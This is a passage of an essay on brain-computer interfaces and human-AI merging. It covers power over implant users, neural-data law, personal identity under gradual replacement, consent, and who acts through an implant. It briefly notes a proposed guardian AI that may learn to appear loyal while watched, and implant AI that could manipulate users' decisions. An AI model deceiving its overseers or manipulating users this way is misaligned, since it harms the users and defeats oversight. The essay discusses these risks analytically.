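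Some electrodes can both record brain activity and stimulate the brain. CorTec's patient used the same hardware for stimulation and for controlling a computer. If only a software setting keeps such a device from stimulating, whoever issues its updates can turn stimulation on.

### The manufacturer

People with implants need software updates. In 2024, soon after Noland Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant, some of its threads slipped out of his brain and his control of the computer cursor got worse. Neuralink restored his performance by changing the software, which he could not have done himself. But a company that can repair a decoder remotely can also change which brain signals count as commands, or remove a function that someone relies on.

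Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect AI models to fill in missing signals as an implant's electrodes wear out. At first this restores what the person meant. As more electrodes fail, the model has to generate more of the signal, and a good model's output will be so plausible that the person may not realise how little of it came from her.

A company also has unusual bargaining power over someone who already has its product in her head. A phone owner who dislikes new terms can buy a different phone. Suppose switching to another implant would cost $60,000 and the new one would last ten years. Her supplier could then charge up to $6,000 a year more than a rival before switching would save her money, even if she ignored the risks of another brain operation. There may also be no rival. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the cost of developing AI models for brain data could leave users dependent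 on the few companies that developed them first.

A manufacturer can also harm its users by abandoning them, as the American company Second Sight did with its Argus II retinal implant. More than 350 people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease, received the implant. Each carried a small processor that passed pictures from a camera to 60 electrodes on the retina, and some valued being able to make out a doorway or a person's outline. Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020. When Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, broke his processor later that year, the company couldn't repair it, which left the intact implant in his eye useless.

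Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris told these patients' stories in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. Argus II users depended on Second Sight's finances, which they could not influence. Second Sight never sought power over anyone's mind, and a company that wanted to control its users would have had a reason to keep the devices working. A woman in Australia was similarly dependent on the maker of her seizure-warning implant, and had to have it taken out when the company collapsed.

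Someone who lost an artificial sense would be back where she was before the operation. A supervisor of AI systems who lost an augmentation might be worse off than before she had it, because she would still be responsible for machines she could no longer follow.

### The employer and the state

An employer who pays for an employee's implant gains some of the manufacturer's power over her, and can already dismiss her. The employer could ask for records of her attention during the working day, or cancel the subscription when she resigned. She might agree to both conditions because everyone else in the office had. Livanis, Voultsos and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, reviewed 56 papers and found that some researchers consider soldiers particularly vulnerable with regard to enhancement. Soldiers must follow orders, so it is hard to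 know whether a soldier who accepts an implant felt free to refuse.

Governments may be able to use people's brain signals without implants. dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) reports a United Nations warning that recordings from a gaming headset or a wellness gadget could one day become evidence against the device's owner.

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make totalitarian rule permanent (niplav cites an earlier version of the argument as "Jack 2020"). Dictatorships often fall because people who have hidden their disloyalty turn against the ruler. Implants might reveal what these people think, whereas ordinary surveillance only records what they do. A government that could also stimulate their brains might punish a rebellious thought as it occurred, or prevent people from feeling anger at the state. Nuclear weapons would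 protect the regime against invasion. Free countries would still occasionally collapse into dictatorship, as they do now, but they would never recover.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let d be the probability that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given century, and r the probability that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at

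r ÷ (r + d)

Suppose that each century an unfree country has a 20% chance of becoming free, and a free country has a 20% chance of becoming unfree. In the long run, half the world's countries would be free. If implants made it impossible for unfree countries to become free, the free share would eventually fall to zero, even if free countries had only a tiny chance of becoming unfree. If that chance stayed at 20% a century, only about a third of the countries that were free at the start would still be free after five centuries.

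The conclusion depends on r falling while d stays the same. If r fell to 2% and d stayed at 20%, about 9% of countries would be free. But if d also fell to 2%, half would be free again. An interface that revealed disloyalty so reliably could also test whether a general meant his oath to the constitution, and would make a coup harder to plan. Rafferty mostly considers what the technology would do for dictators.

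His evidence that states could control people this way is also weaker than it looks. Two of the studies he cites, on reinforcing behaviour and producing aversion, used mice whose neurons had been genetically altered to respond to light. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that present systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts without much cooperation and training from the user. A dissident could refuse to help calibrate a decoder meant to expose her. The police might threaten her into helping, but they would then have to work out whether she was calibrating it honestly.

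Implanting a whole population would also be slow. In a country of 50 million people, a thousand surgical teams that each performed five operations a day, 250 days a year, would take 40 years. A dictator could start with the 5,000 officials and officers most able to overthrow him, and the same teams could implant them in a day. Control of this smaller group seems the more plausible danger. The dictator would still have to trust the technicians who ran the system or, if they had implants too, whoever controlled those.

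Rafferty considers several ways to prevent all this and has doubts about most of them. Governments can ban implants for healthy people, but they often suspend inconvenient protections in a crisis. Implants would also be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, whose spread is limited partly by controlling enriched uranium, because implants need no comparably scarce material. Companies could concentrate on wearable devices that mainly read brain activity, in the hope that customers would be content with them, but Rafferty thinks these might make people want more powerful ones.

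His worry doesn't depend on his whole theory of history. A government that wanted access to its citizens' implants would only have to make the manufacturers provide it, and he notes that even democratic governments often make technology companies hand over information.

### Intruders

Someone who breaks into an implant gets whatever powers its software already gives other people. If the device only records brain activity, the intruder might steal recordings or change the words that a speech decoder produces. If it also stimulates the brain, he might cause pain or distress. Livanis and colleagues found a growing number of papers on unauthorised access to brain-computer interfaces, and judged that the security of these systems is not yet mature.

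If a manufacturer gives up a power over an implant, an intruder can't use that power either. A device with no stimulating circuit, for example, can't hurt anyone by stimulation, even if an intruder controls it. But a company that gave up all remote access couldn't have helped Arbaugh when his threads came loose. A compromise would be to require the user's consent for every update, though the user would need an independent expert to explain each one.

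Rafferty suggests that security flaws might one day help outsiders free people from a regime's implants. Exploiting those flaws could also injure anyone who relied on an implant for medical reasons, and a regime that expected such an attack would have strong reason to fix the flaws.

### What the safeguards would prevent

Most new laws in this area protect information. Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity as well as the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a politician who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The company stored recordings of his brain activity on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings and held that it needed his specific consent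 to use them in research, even if it removed his name.

The judgment gives people in Chile a way to stop a company from keeping brain recordings under a vague agreement. It would be less useful to someone who needs an implant every day. Girardi could stop wearing his headset, but a person who speaks through an implant might not want to quarrel with the company that runs it.

Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* counted ten US states that had drafted laws on neural data by March 2026, four of which had passed them. Colorado's took effect first, in August 2024, followed by California's in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025, and Connecticut's in July 2026. These laws give people more say over who may collect or share their neural data, but they define it differently. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system, so it may exclude signals from the nerves of the arm, which some wristbands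 use to control computers. Colorado's includes those nerves, but the definition Mondaq quotes covers biological data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, "for identification purposes". A company that used brain signals to influence a customer whose name it already knew might argue that the definition didn't apply.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to fill such gaps. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data. That could help a customer if the manufacturer of her implant had lied to her.

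British law does not automatically give brain data the extra protection it gives health records. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that this surprised twenty members of the public who considered the matter for the UK's data regulator in 2026. They wanted a separate legal category for brain data and clearer requests for consent. A 2025 Act lets the government add new kinds of data to the protected list.

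In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that putting neural data on such lists is not enough. A ban on sharing data, for one, would not stop the implant that gained six extra approvals a day, because it could do this without sending any recordings outside the company. The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems from using techniques that people are unaware of to distort their decisions, if this is likely to cause significant harm. But a victim would first have to discover the manipulation, and six extra approvals might not count as significant harm until one of them went badly wrong.

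UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first worldwide ethical framework for neurotechnology in November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Neurodatos*. In it, UNESCO warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity, advises against non-medical use by children, and calls for explicit consent. These recommendations cover pressures that privacy laws tend to miss, but they aren't binding until governments turn them into law, which the governments that worry Rafferty are the least likely to do.

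Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a model law that would make the provider of a brain-computer interface a fiduciary. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, to act in another person's interests because that person can't easily check what they do. The provider would owe its customers duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. It could not use neural data against a customer's interests, would have to test its AI for manipulative behaviour and keep monitoring it, and could share the customer's data only for the customer's benefit and with their consent. It would also have to be able to explain the important decisions its AI systems made.

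They want engineers to build the same duties into the device. One AI model would decode her signals and propose an action, and a separate "guardian" model would check the proposal before the device acted. Suppose the decoder picked up brain activity that comes before she is aware of deciding to reach for a cup. The guardian would let the device prepare so that it could respond faster, but would not let it move a robotic arm until she consciously intended to reach.

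This is the only one of these proposals that deals with the moment when an implant acts, and it would forbid stimulation that serves the company's profits more than the user. But it depends heavily on the guardian, which has to detect a conscious intention in the same imperfect signals the decoder uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that a model may learn to appear loyal while its trainers are watching. They also accept that a company can alter its own safeguards when money is short, so they want outside inspectors and courts to enforce the duties as well.

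A guardian that models a person's best interests well enough to overrule the decoder might also overrule a choice she really made, to protect her from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting her override the guardian. That preserves her control, unless a manipulative implant has already influenced her decision.

Even a loyal manufacturer can go bankrupt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that an independent trust hold users' neural data, so that a failing company couldn't sell it. But a trust that held only data could not have repaired Jeroen Perk's processor. Users like him would also need a repair fund, a stock of spare parts, and the right for another company to take over the software.

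### If only some people have implants

Brain implants may be very expensive, at least at first. Livanis and colleagues note that insurers may be reluctant to pay for them even when the implants would help disabled people. Insurers would have even less reason to pay for healthy people who want an advantage at work. Quartz warns of a "super-class" of people who could afford AI-powered enhancements that others couldn't.

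Successful augmentation would affect who governs as well as who earns the most. If only a few hundred people could follow what the most capable AI systems were doing, a parliament could still pass laws about those systems, but its members would have to rely on those people to tell them what the systems did and whether a law was working. Parliament would keep its authority while much of its control passed to these advisers. Governments already depend on experts, but they can usually ask a second expert with different interests. That would be harder if everyone who understood the subject used the same company's implant.

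Niplav thinks that any attempt to give people superhuman intelligence would most likely produce a small group of augmented people, and worries that they might become "drunk with power". Even well-meaning members might correctly believe that they understand the machines better than anyone else, and still prefer policies that suit people like themselves.

Even if implants were cheap, some people could have much more control over theirs than others with the same model. A rich user could buy her device outright and pay her own engineers to inspect it. A poorer user might get hers free from her employer, or from a company that wanted her data, and have to accept their conditions. Public funding would avoid that, but the state would then help choose the supplier and the terms.

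## Would the merged being still be the same person?

The argument for merging assumes that people who merge with machines will still exist afterwards. Suppose the head of an electricity company merges with an AI to keep control of the systems that run the grid, and the process changes her so much that she ceases to exist. Someone with her name, face and passwords would still run the company, but she would have lost control to a successor, just as if she had died and the board had appointed someone else.

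The board might not notice. The successor would remember choosing the merger and would tell them that it had gone well.

### Schneider's warning

In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly "end their life in the process". Her argument starts from essential properties, the ones a thing must keep for as long as it exists. A person who gave up one of hers would stop existing, however intelligent the being that replaced her. Before merging with an AI, a person therefore needs to know what her essential properties are, which philosophers have disagreed about for centuries.

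Losing consciousness is a separate danger. If microchips can't support consciousness, someone who replaced the wrong parts of her brain would become what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves as she did but experiences nothing. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, point out that the merged being might be fully conscious and still be somebody else. They expect the question about consciousness to be easier to answer than the one about identity. In Schneider's "chip test", surgeons would replace a small area of a patient's brain with a chip, and researchers would check whether she reported losing part of her experience. This could catch a bad chip, but a chip that perfectly copied the old tissue's effects on her speech would make her report no loss even if there was one.

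Schneider mainly argues against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing, which could continue in a computer. Ray Kurzweil, who holds a version of this view, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water keeps changing.

Schneider answers with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005). Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake climbs out of the scanner as ill as before. The android takes over his possessions and legal identity, while Jake goes to live out his days on the moon. If having the same pattern were enough to make someone Jake, both would be Jake, but they are two people in different places. One remedy is to add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Only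 the man who climbed out of the scanner has such a path back to Jake before the scan, so the android replaces Jake and doesn't extend his life.

This is a good argument against copying but a weaker one against merging, because a gradual merger leaves no original behind. Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that may soon sell a package called Merge, which would gradually move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They recommend "metaphysical humility" about whether the customer would survive, since nobody knows which theory of survival is right, and provisionally advise people to prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace brain tissue. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute to customers, much as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

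### Brain, mind and what matters

On one account of survival, a person is her brain or her living body, and she survives as long as it does. Turner and Schneider conclude that Merge would be unsafe if the brain version is true, because Merge replaces parts of the brain with AI components.

Psychological accounts, which go back to John Locke, tie survival to memories, beliefs and character instead. A person could then survive in a computer if enough of these carried over. Advocates of merging often add that the mind is like software. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and that equations don't exist in time or cause anything, whereas people do both. A defender could reply that a person is a program running on a particular machine. That makes the person concrete, but it also means that the machine matters, and the comparison with software was attractive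 because it implied that the machine didn't.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two different bodies, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, since they are not the same person as each other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that he had survived with it, and it is hard to see how the other half's survival could mean that he died. Parfit concluded that what matters is whether somebody in the future will have the right psychological links to the person now, not whether they will be the same person.

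Some philosophers deny that there is any self to survive. Schneider notes that someone who holds this view might still choose to enhance herself because she would like her "successor" to be superintelligent. That wish is coherent, but it doesn't give her a way to stay in control.

### One per cent at a time

Suppose the head of the electricity company buys something like Merge, and surgeons replace 1% of her thinking at a time, in a hundred operations over five years, or about one every 18 days. The new parts could do exactly what the old ones did (the faithful version) or change how she thinks (the improved version). She would need the improved version to keep up with the machines, and the table applies the accounts to that version.

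| Account | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 99% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same brain | She survives | No clear answer | She has almost certainly gone |
| Same living body | She survives | She survives | She survives if her body still lives |
| Psychological continuity | She survives | She survives | She survives |
| Parfit | About nine tenths of what matters remains | About half remains | About a hundredth remains |

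The brain account is easy to apply at 10%, since people survive strokes that destroy a lot of tissue. It is much harder to apply at 50%. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting half of a child's brain, and the child survives, so perhaps the woman does too. At 99% there is hardly any brain left for her to be. No single operation looks fatal, so a defender of this account may have to accept that there is no sharp line, just as no single hair's loss makes a man bald.

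Kurzweil might object that her brain was already replacing its own molecules before the surgery. The defender can answer that her living tissue was renewing itself as living tissue, whereas the surgeons are replacing it with machine parts. For someone who thinks that a person is a living animal, it doesn't matter how much of the thinking the brain still does. On that view, she remains the same animal, and so the same person, as long as she has enough tissue left to keep her body alive.

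The psychological account gives its surprising answer because continuity, in Parfit's version, needs only an unbroken series of strong connections between stages of a life. Two stages are strongly connected if they share at least half as many psychological links as people normally keep from one day to the next. Each operation leaves 99% of her thinking unchanged, so the series never breaks, even though at the end she has only 1% in common with the woman who started.

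If the surgeons did the first 99 operations in one afternoon, the chain would break and she would be dead. But the being who woke up could be exactly the same as if the operations had been spread out, and it seems odd that her survival should depend on their timing. On the other hand, a woman of fifty may have very little in common with the child she was at four, and nobody thinks that the child died.

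Parfit's answer avoids this oddity because he cares about the links, which come in degrees, as well as the chain. At 50%, there may be no fact about whether she is the same person, and once she knows what has changed, she knows everything important. In the faithful version, nothing has changed psychologically, so he would say everything that matters remains even at 99%. The answers on the brain account stay the same.

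The percentages count every part of her thinking equally, but for control, it matters more which parts are replaced than how many. Suppose the first ten operations replace whatever makes her care about keeping the lights on in poor districts. On every account in the table, she survives at 10%, but the company is already run by someone without that concern. If the surgeons left her aims until last, a being at 90% might still run the grid as she would have wished.

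By the end most of her thinking is software, and whoever stores it might run a second copy. Many psychological theorists hold that a person survives only if she has a single successor, so somebody could end her life by starting the copy in another building. Parfit thought it irrational to care about this rule. The company would still have to care whether she had one successor or two, because two successors would both remember being its head and might give the engineers different orders.

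### What implant users report

No implant has replaced anything like 1% of a healthy person's thinking, but some users have felt that a device changed who they were. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen people in Australia who had tested an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. The implant recorded activity on the surface of the brain and sent warnings to a hand-held unit. It didn't stimulate the brain, so any effect on the users' sense of themselves probably came from the information it gave them or from living with the equipment.

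Four of the six users felt more confident or more in control. One of these four said that the device hadn't changed him as a person. A fifth user mostly ignored the device. Patient 3 had never thought of herself as an epileptic. The constant warnings made her feel ill all the time, and she became depressed. Patient 6 felt that the device had become part of her: "it was me, it became me".

Her words match those of Rita Leggett, whom Christine Kenneally profiled in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (*New Yorker*, 2021). Leggett had suffered seizures since birth and had never had a self she could trust. After she received the implant in 2010, a red light warned her of seizures in time to take medication, and she stopped having them. In 2013 the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant because nobody would be left to repair it. She felt she had left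 part of herself behind. When Kenneally visited more than six years later, Leggett wept and said, "I miss my device."

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which appears to concern the same woman, describes interviews over six years and reports lasting trauma after the removal, which it claims "robbed" her of abilities she had gained from the device. Leggett gave Kenneally a gentler account, saying she was grateful to the doctors, who had let her keep the implant as long as they could, and would love another one. She has learned to recognise the feeling that comes before a seizure, takes medication when she notices it, and no longer has seizures.

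Gilbert and colleagues say that their findings don't generalise to other patients, and that they can't isolate what caused the changes. Gilbert first spoke to Leggett two years after she had lost the device, so grief may have affected her memory of it. Gilbert's team counted only two of the six patients as having a changed sense of self. *Narrative Devices* rereads the interviews and argues that the team's idea of a change in identity was too narrow.

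Stimulating implants often trouble their users less, though they might seem more intrusive. *Becoming more oneself?* studied people with electrodes implanted for obsessive-compulsive disorder. No participant felt alienated by the device, and one compared hers to a new hip. The paper also cites earlier research in which three of 29 people with Parkinson's disease struggled to accept their implants. One of the three came to accept hers after making an artwork from her chest X-ray. A participant in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

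None of this shows that an implant has ended anybody's life in Schneider's sense. Leggett told Kenneally about her childhood, and she had the same body and nearly all the same brain before, during and after the implant. On each account in the table, she survived both operations. People also say that a divorce or a religious conversion made them a new person, without meaning that the earlier person died.

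Leggett's testimony counts for more on the narrative view, another psychological account that Turner and Schneider discuss. It holds that a person also needs a story that connects the parts of her life, and Leggett's story changed twice. Turner and Schneider worry about devices that write the story for the person, such as a wearable camera with software that edits its pictures into a diary. Someone who relied on one might end up with a biography instead of an autobiography. A supervisor who read her AI's summary to find out what she had decided last week would be in a similar position.

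### Who may agree to remove or change the device?

Even if the same person survives, she may no longer want what she agreed to. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) consider a trial participant who signs a form saying that surgeons will remove her implant at the end. They distinguish whether her consent was valid when she signed from whether it still settles if the implant should be removed once she depends on it and feels it is part of her. She may have understood every risk on the form, but she couldn't have known what it would be like to live with the implant and then face losing it.

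Zhao and Lin would therefore ask her again when she can control the device reliably, when it starts to affect her daily life, when the trial is about to end, and whenever she says she wants to keep it or have it removed. She could leave the research without giving up the implant. If the device had become part of how she acts, the default would be to keep it unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors couldn't manage. If she could no longer decide for herself, a surrogate would decide based on her known values.

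Their argument rests on ethical reasoning and a few published cases, so it can't show how often people change their minds. They also admit that keeping an old implant can lead to infection, prevent someone from getting a better one, or leave her with hardware that nobody maintains. Leggett's doctors faced this last problem. Zhao and Lin point out that China's Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant, but no matching arrangement exists for keeping one.

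Kenneally describes a harder case, in which a woman in a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression became suicidal after her operation. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it hadn't yet had a fair chance to work. They told her that she wasn't competent to decide, although her long emails to Gilbert seemed rational to him. Leggett's implant only gave her warnings, but a stimulator might cause the patient's wish to keep it. Doctors could ask such a patient whether she wants to keep the implant, once with the current on and once with it off, but with it off her depression might influence her answer. If the two answers differed, neither setting would obviously be the neutral one.

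Zhao and Lin say little about changes to a device that stays implanted. Their reasoning seems to apply to these too, since a software update could take away a familiar way of acting, as surgery could. Asking for consent to every small adjustment would be impractical with a decoder that adapts constantly. The user would instead need to agree to limits on what it may change and be able to go back to an earlier version.

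Someone who merged in order to control machines might sensibly leave instructions to disconnect her if she ever began approving everything the AI proposed. But the rule that her present wishes come first would let her overrule those instructions later. Such instructions are a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Zhao and Lin reject these contracts when a competent person has changed her mind. They are right about patients, whose bodies are at stake. The electricity company, however, can protect the grid by cancelling its head's passwords and letting her keep the implant.

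### A model of the two risks

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to model both worries mathematically. Identity risk is the risk that an augmentation changes who the user is. Consent authenticity risk is the risk that her decisions stop being her own because a machine has influenced them. Kitamura compares implants, brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and a hybrid of the two.

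The model defines identity risk as a function f(S) of the size S of the added organoid, where f(0) = 0 and f rises with S. An implant contains no organoid, so its identity risk is zero by definition. This is no evidence that implants are safe for identity, and neither Leggett's experience nor the hundred operations could change that result. The hybrid comes out safer than an organoid alone because, if both must add the same total capacity and a machine supplies some of it, the hybrid needs less tissue.

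The treatment of consent is more interesting. Kitamura assumes that the processing which directly settles whether consent is valid must happen in the user's own brain. Let B be the brain's capacity, and F the flow of information between brain and machine that a decision requires. The amount of consent she can give is g(B, F), which rises with both. Since her brain has to handle the flow, F can't exceed B, and so

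g(B, F) ≤ g(B, B)

The limit stays the same however powerful the machine becomes. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a faster link doesn't make people judge plans faster. But Kitamura hasn't measured anything, and the conclusion depends on the assumption about the brain. Anyone who accepts that a mind can extend into a notebook would probably reject that assumption.

Kitamura also concludes that organoids remove the limit, because the added tissue counts as part of the user's brain and can grow indefinitely. But in the same model, that tissue is a growing threat to the user's identity. If a large organoid had turned her into someone else, her successor would be giving the extra consent.

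## When someone acts through an implant, who is acting?

Even if a person survives merging with a machine, some of what the machine does for her may not be her own action. When Noland Arbaugh plays chess through his Neuralink implant, he thinks of a move and a pawn moves on the screen. Most people would say that he moved the pawn. Whether they would be right to say the same when the machine does more of the work depends on what makes something a person's action.

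### What makes a movement an action

Bioethics Today's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action* takes up a question from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If we subtract the fact that a woman's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it, what is left? Her arm might also go up because a doctor lifts it or a muscle spasms, and then she hasn't done anything.

The standard answer, which owes most to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, is that an event is an action if the agent's intention causes it in the right way. Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The loosening of his grip is not an action, even though his wish caused it and the other man fell as a result.

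This theory does not require the agent's body to move. Doing a sum in one's head is an action, for example. So a man who cannot move at all can still act if his intention causes the result in the right way.

Arbaugh can still count as moving the pawn even though the immediate cause of its movement is the decoder's output, just as people raise their own arms even though the immediate cause is a contracting muscle. But the decoder carries out intentions less dependably, because it makes a statistical guess many times a second, while a healthy arm very seldom reaches for the wrong cup.

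Steffen Steinert and colleagues applied the causal theory to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in 2018. They sort the devices by what the user has to do. With an active BCI, she performs a mental task, such as imagining moving her right hand. With a reactive BCI, she might attend to one of several flashing letters, and the device detects her brain's response about 300 milliseconds after that letter flashes. A passive BCI monitors a state such as tiredness and requires no mental task. Steinert and colleagues count the results of active and reactive devices as actions when they come from the user's intention. If a passive device turns up the lights because she is drowsy, that is not her action.

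Steinert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control. A person has executory control over an event if she gives the command that starts it, guidance control if she can steer it while it is happening, and veto control if she can stop it. They propose that the event is her action only if she starts or steers it, so being able to stop it isn't enough. An interface that predicted what she wanted and went ahead by itself would leave her with only a veto, so what it did wouldn't be her action. They accept that, by the same rule, the gestures people make without noticing while they talk aren't actions either.

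Even when a BCI user does act, she acts indirectly. Philosophers call raising an arm a basic action, because people don't do it by doing something else. Waving to a friend is non-basic, because people do it by raising an arm. Moving an artificial arm through a BCI is also non-basic, because the user does it by imagining or attending to something. Glannon (2014), in *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces*, adds that ordinary movements become automatic with practice, but that a severely paralysed person must keep paying attention to operate an interface. This may depend on the device, as Arbaugh has said that imagining the cursor's movement "just became intuitive".

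### When imagining is enough

Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, imagine a man called Bob who controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining its movements. During an argument, the arm punches Alex in the head, and Bob says he didn't intend it. If he had used his own fist, few people would believe him. With the robotic arm, he may have intended the punch, but an unbidden thought of punching Alex may also have set off the arm, or the decoder may have mistaken some other brain signal for a command.

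A device that responds to what its user imagines could act before the user has decided to. With an ordinary arm, a man can picture himself throwing a plate at the wall without throwing it, because throwing it also takes a decision. Rainey and colleagues call what turns a plan into action the "I" factor, and point out that nobody knows what it consists of in the brain. For example, someone may intend to make coffee the whole time she is reading a paper, and nothing obvious marks the moment when she gets up to make it.

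Speech decoders have a similar problem, since they might say aloud what a person was only saying to herself. Rainey and colleagues suggest letting her hear each sentence privately before the device speaks it. She could then veto it, though conversation would probably be slower than normal. A preview would suit a robotic arm less well, because the arm is already tiring to control and its user may need to move quickly.

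Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, applies the worry to Arbaugh's chess. Drawing on the philosophers Alfred Mele and John Searle, Mehta holds that an action is intentional only if it matches what the agent intended and the agent guides how it is carried out. Arbaugh has two intentions, to imagine the pawn moving to the square d3 and to move it there on the screen. Before he settles on d3, he may also picture the pawn on d4 and consider how his opponent would reply.

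Contemplating one move and intending another activate overlapping areas of the brain, and Mehta argues that no known neural signature separates them. The decoder responds to whichever pattern crosses its threshold, so if the pattern for d4 does, the pawn goes to d4. Mehta calls this a voluntary but unintentional action, because Arbaugh willingly imagined the move but didn't intend to make it.

Engineers could raise the threshold so that only the most vivid imagining counted. Mehta replies that vividness varies greatly between people and that nobody has shown that it reliably indicates intention. People with aphantasia can't form mental pictures at will, so a decoder that relied on vivid pictures might not work for them. Users can also train themselves to produce clearer signals, but the training is long and tiring.

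The chess example doesn't fit Arbaugh's implant very well. His decoder controls a cursor, so to play d4 he has to move the cursor to the pawn and select it, then do the same for the new square. A stray thought about d4 might nudge the cursor, but it would be very unlikely to complete the move. The danger is greater with a device that decodes goals. Mehta cites a 2015 experiment by Tyson Aflalo and colleagues, who recorded from a paralysed man's posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements. They could decode the goal of an imagined movement as well as its path.

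Some evidence also suggests that engineers can distinguish attempted speech from imagined speech. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported that, in four people with implants in the motor cortex, inner speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The researchers could train a decoder to ignore inner speech. They also tested a system that decoded it only after the user thought of a keyword. These methods do not identify intention in general, but a decoder may only need to recognise when one person is trying to do one kind of thing.

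Mehta criticises Steinert and colleagues for explaining when a user experiences something as an action, rather than when it is one. This is a little unfair, since they discuss the experience separately and use the causal theory to decide what counts as an action. The accounts differ more over the misfired move to d4. By Steinert and colleagues' test, the move isn't Arbaugh's action if he never gave the command. Mehta says it is Arbaugh's voluntary action but not an intentional one. Rainey and colleagues raise the possibility that a user's act is complete once he has triggered the device, which would make the pawn's movement a result of something Arbaugh did.

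Mehta's description seems the least natural of the three. A waiter who trips while carrying a tray was walking voluntarily, but we wouldn't say he spilled the soup voluntarily.

Steinert and colleagues also suggest that a BCI could make some actions more deliberate than usual. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity builds up before people are aware of deciding to move, which led some to doubt that conscious decisions start movements. An active BCI seems to avoid this doubt, since it responds only when the user performs a mental task that takes conscious effort. But Mehta cites research that found the same build-up when people only imagined moving. Unconscious activity may also start the imagining, in which case the doubt applies to the mental task instead.

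### Feeling like the one who did it

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action. Researchers can ask people about it, but people may say what they think is expected of them. A less direct measure, called intentional binding, uses the fact that a deliberate act and its effect seem closer together in time than they are.

Suppose a tone sounds 400 milliseconds after a key goes down. A woman might judge the gap to be 330 milliseconds if she pressed the key deliberately, but 390 if a machine pushed her finger down. The binding would be the 60-millisecond difference. Psychologists disagree about whether binding measures agency in particular or just the belief that one event caused another, so it's best to use it together with direct questions.

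Le Bars, Chokron and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface*, predict that binding will be weaker with a BCI than with ordinary movement, because the devices are slower and less accurate, but they did not test this. Earlier that year, Emilie Caspar and colleagues had published two studies in which volunteers wearing scalp electrodes learned to control a robotic hand by imagining movements. The volunteers pressed keys with the hand and estimated how long a tone took to follow. The researchers compared the results with those from ordinary key presses and also asked the volunteers how much control they felt.

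Having less control over the robotic hand appeared to weaken the volunteers' sense of agency, but the lack of bodily sensation from it did not. Those who controlled the hand better also felt more strongly that it was theirs. So Le Bars and colleagues may be right that unreliable devices weaken the sense of agency, though the absence of a moving body seems to matter less than one might expect.

In 2022, Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man who was paralysed in all four limbs and had electrodes in his motor cortex. When he tried to move his hand, the researchers made the feedback either match the decoded command or contradict it. He felt more strongly that he had caused the movement when the feedback matched. Activity in his motor cortex also reflected the mismatches and his sense of agency, and this affected how well the interface worked. The study had only one participant, so it is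 unclear how far the result generalises, but it suggests that a user's brain signals may become harder to decode when the user stops feeling in charge.

In both experiments, the feeling of agency depended on whether what happened fitted what the person was trying to do. Such a match is usually good evidence that she caused the result, but it can mislead her. In a 2014 experiment by Rutger Vlek and colleagues, participants used a fake BCI to try to control a virtual hand on a screen. They rated their control highly, although they had none. Nathan Evans and colleagues showed the opposite error in 2015. When they delayed the visual result of participants' brain signals, the participants felt less agency, even though their signals were still producing the result.

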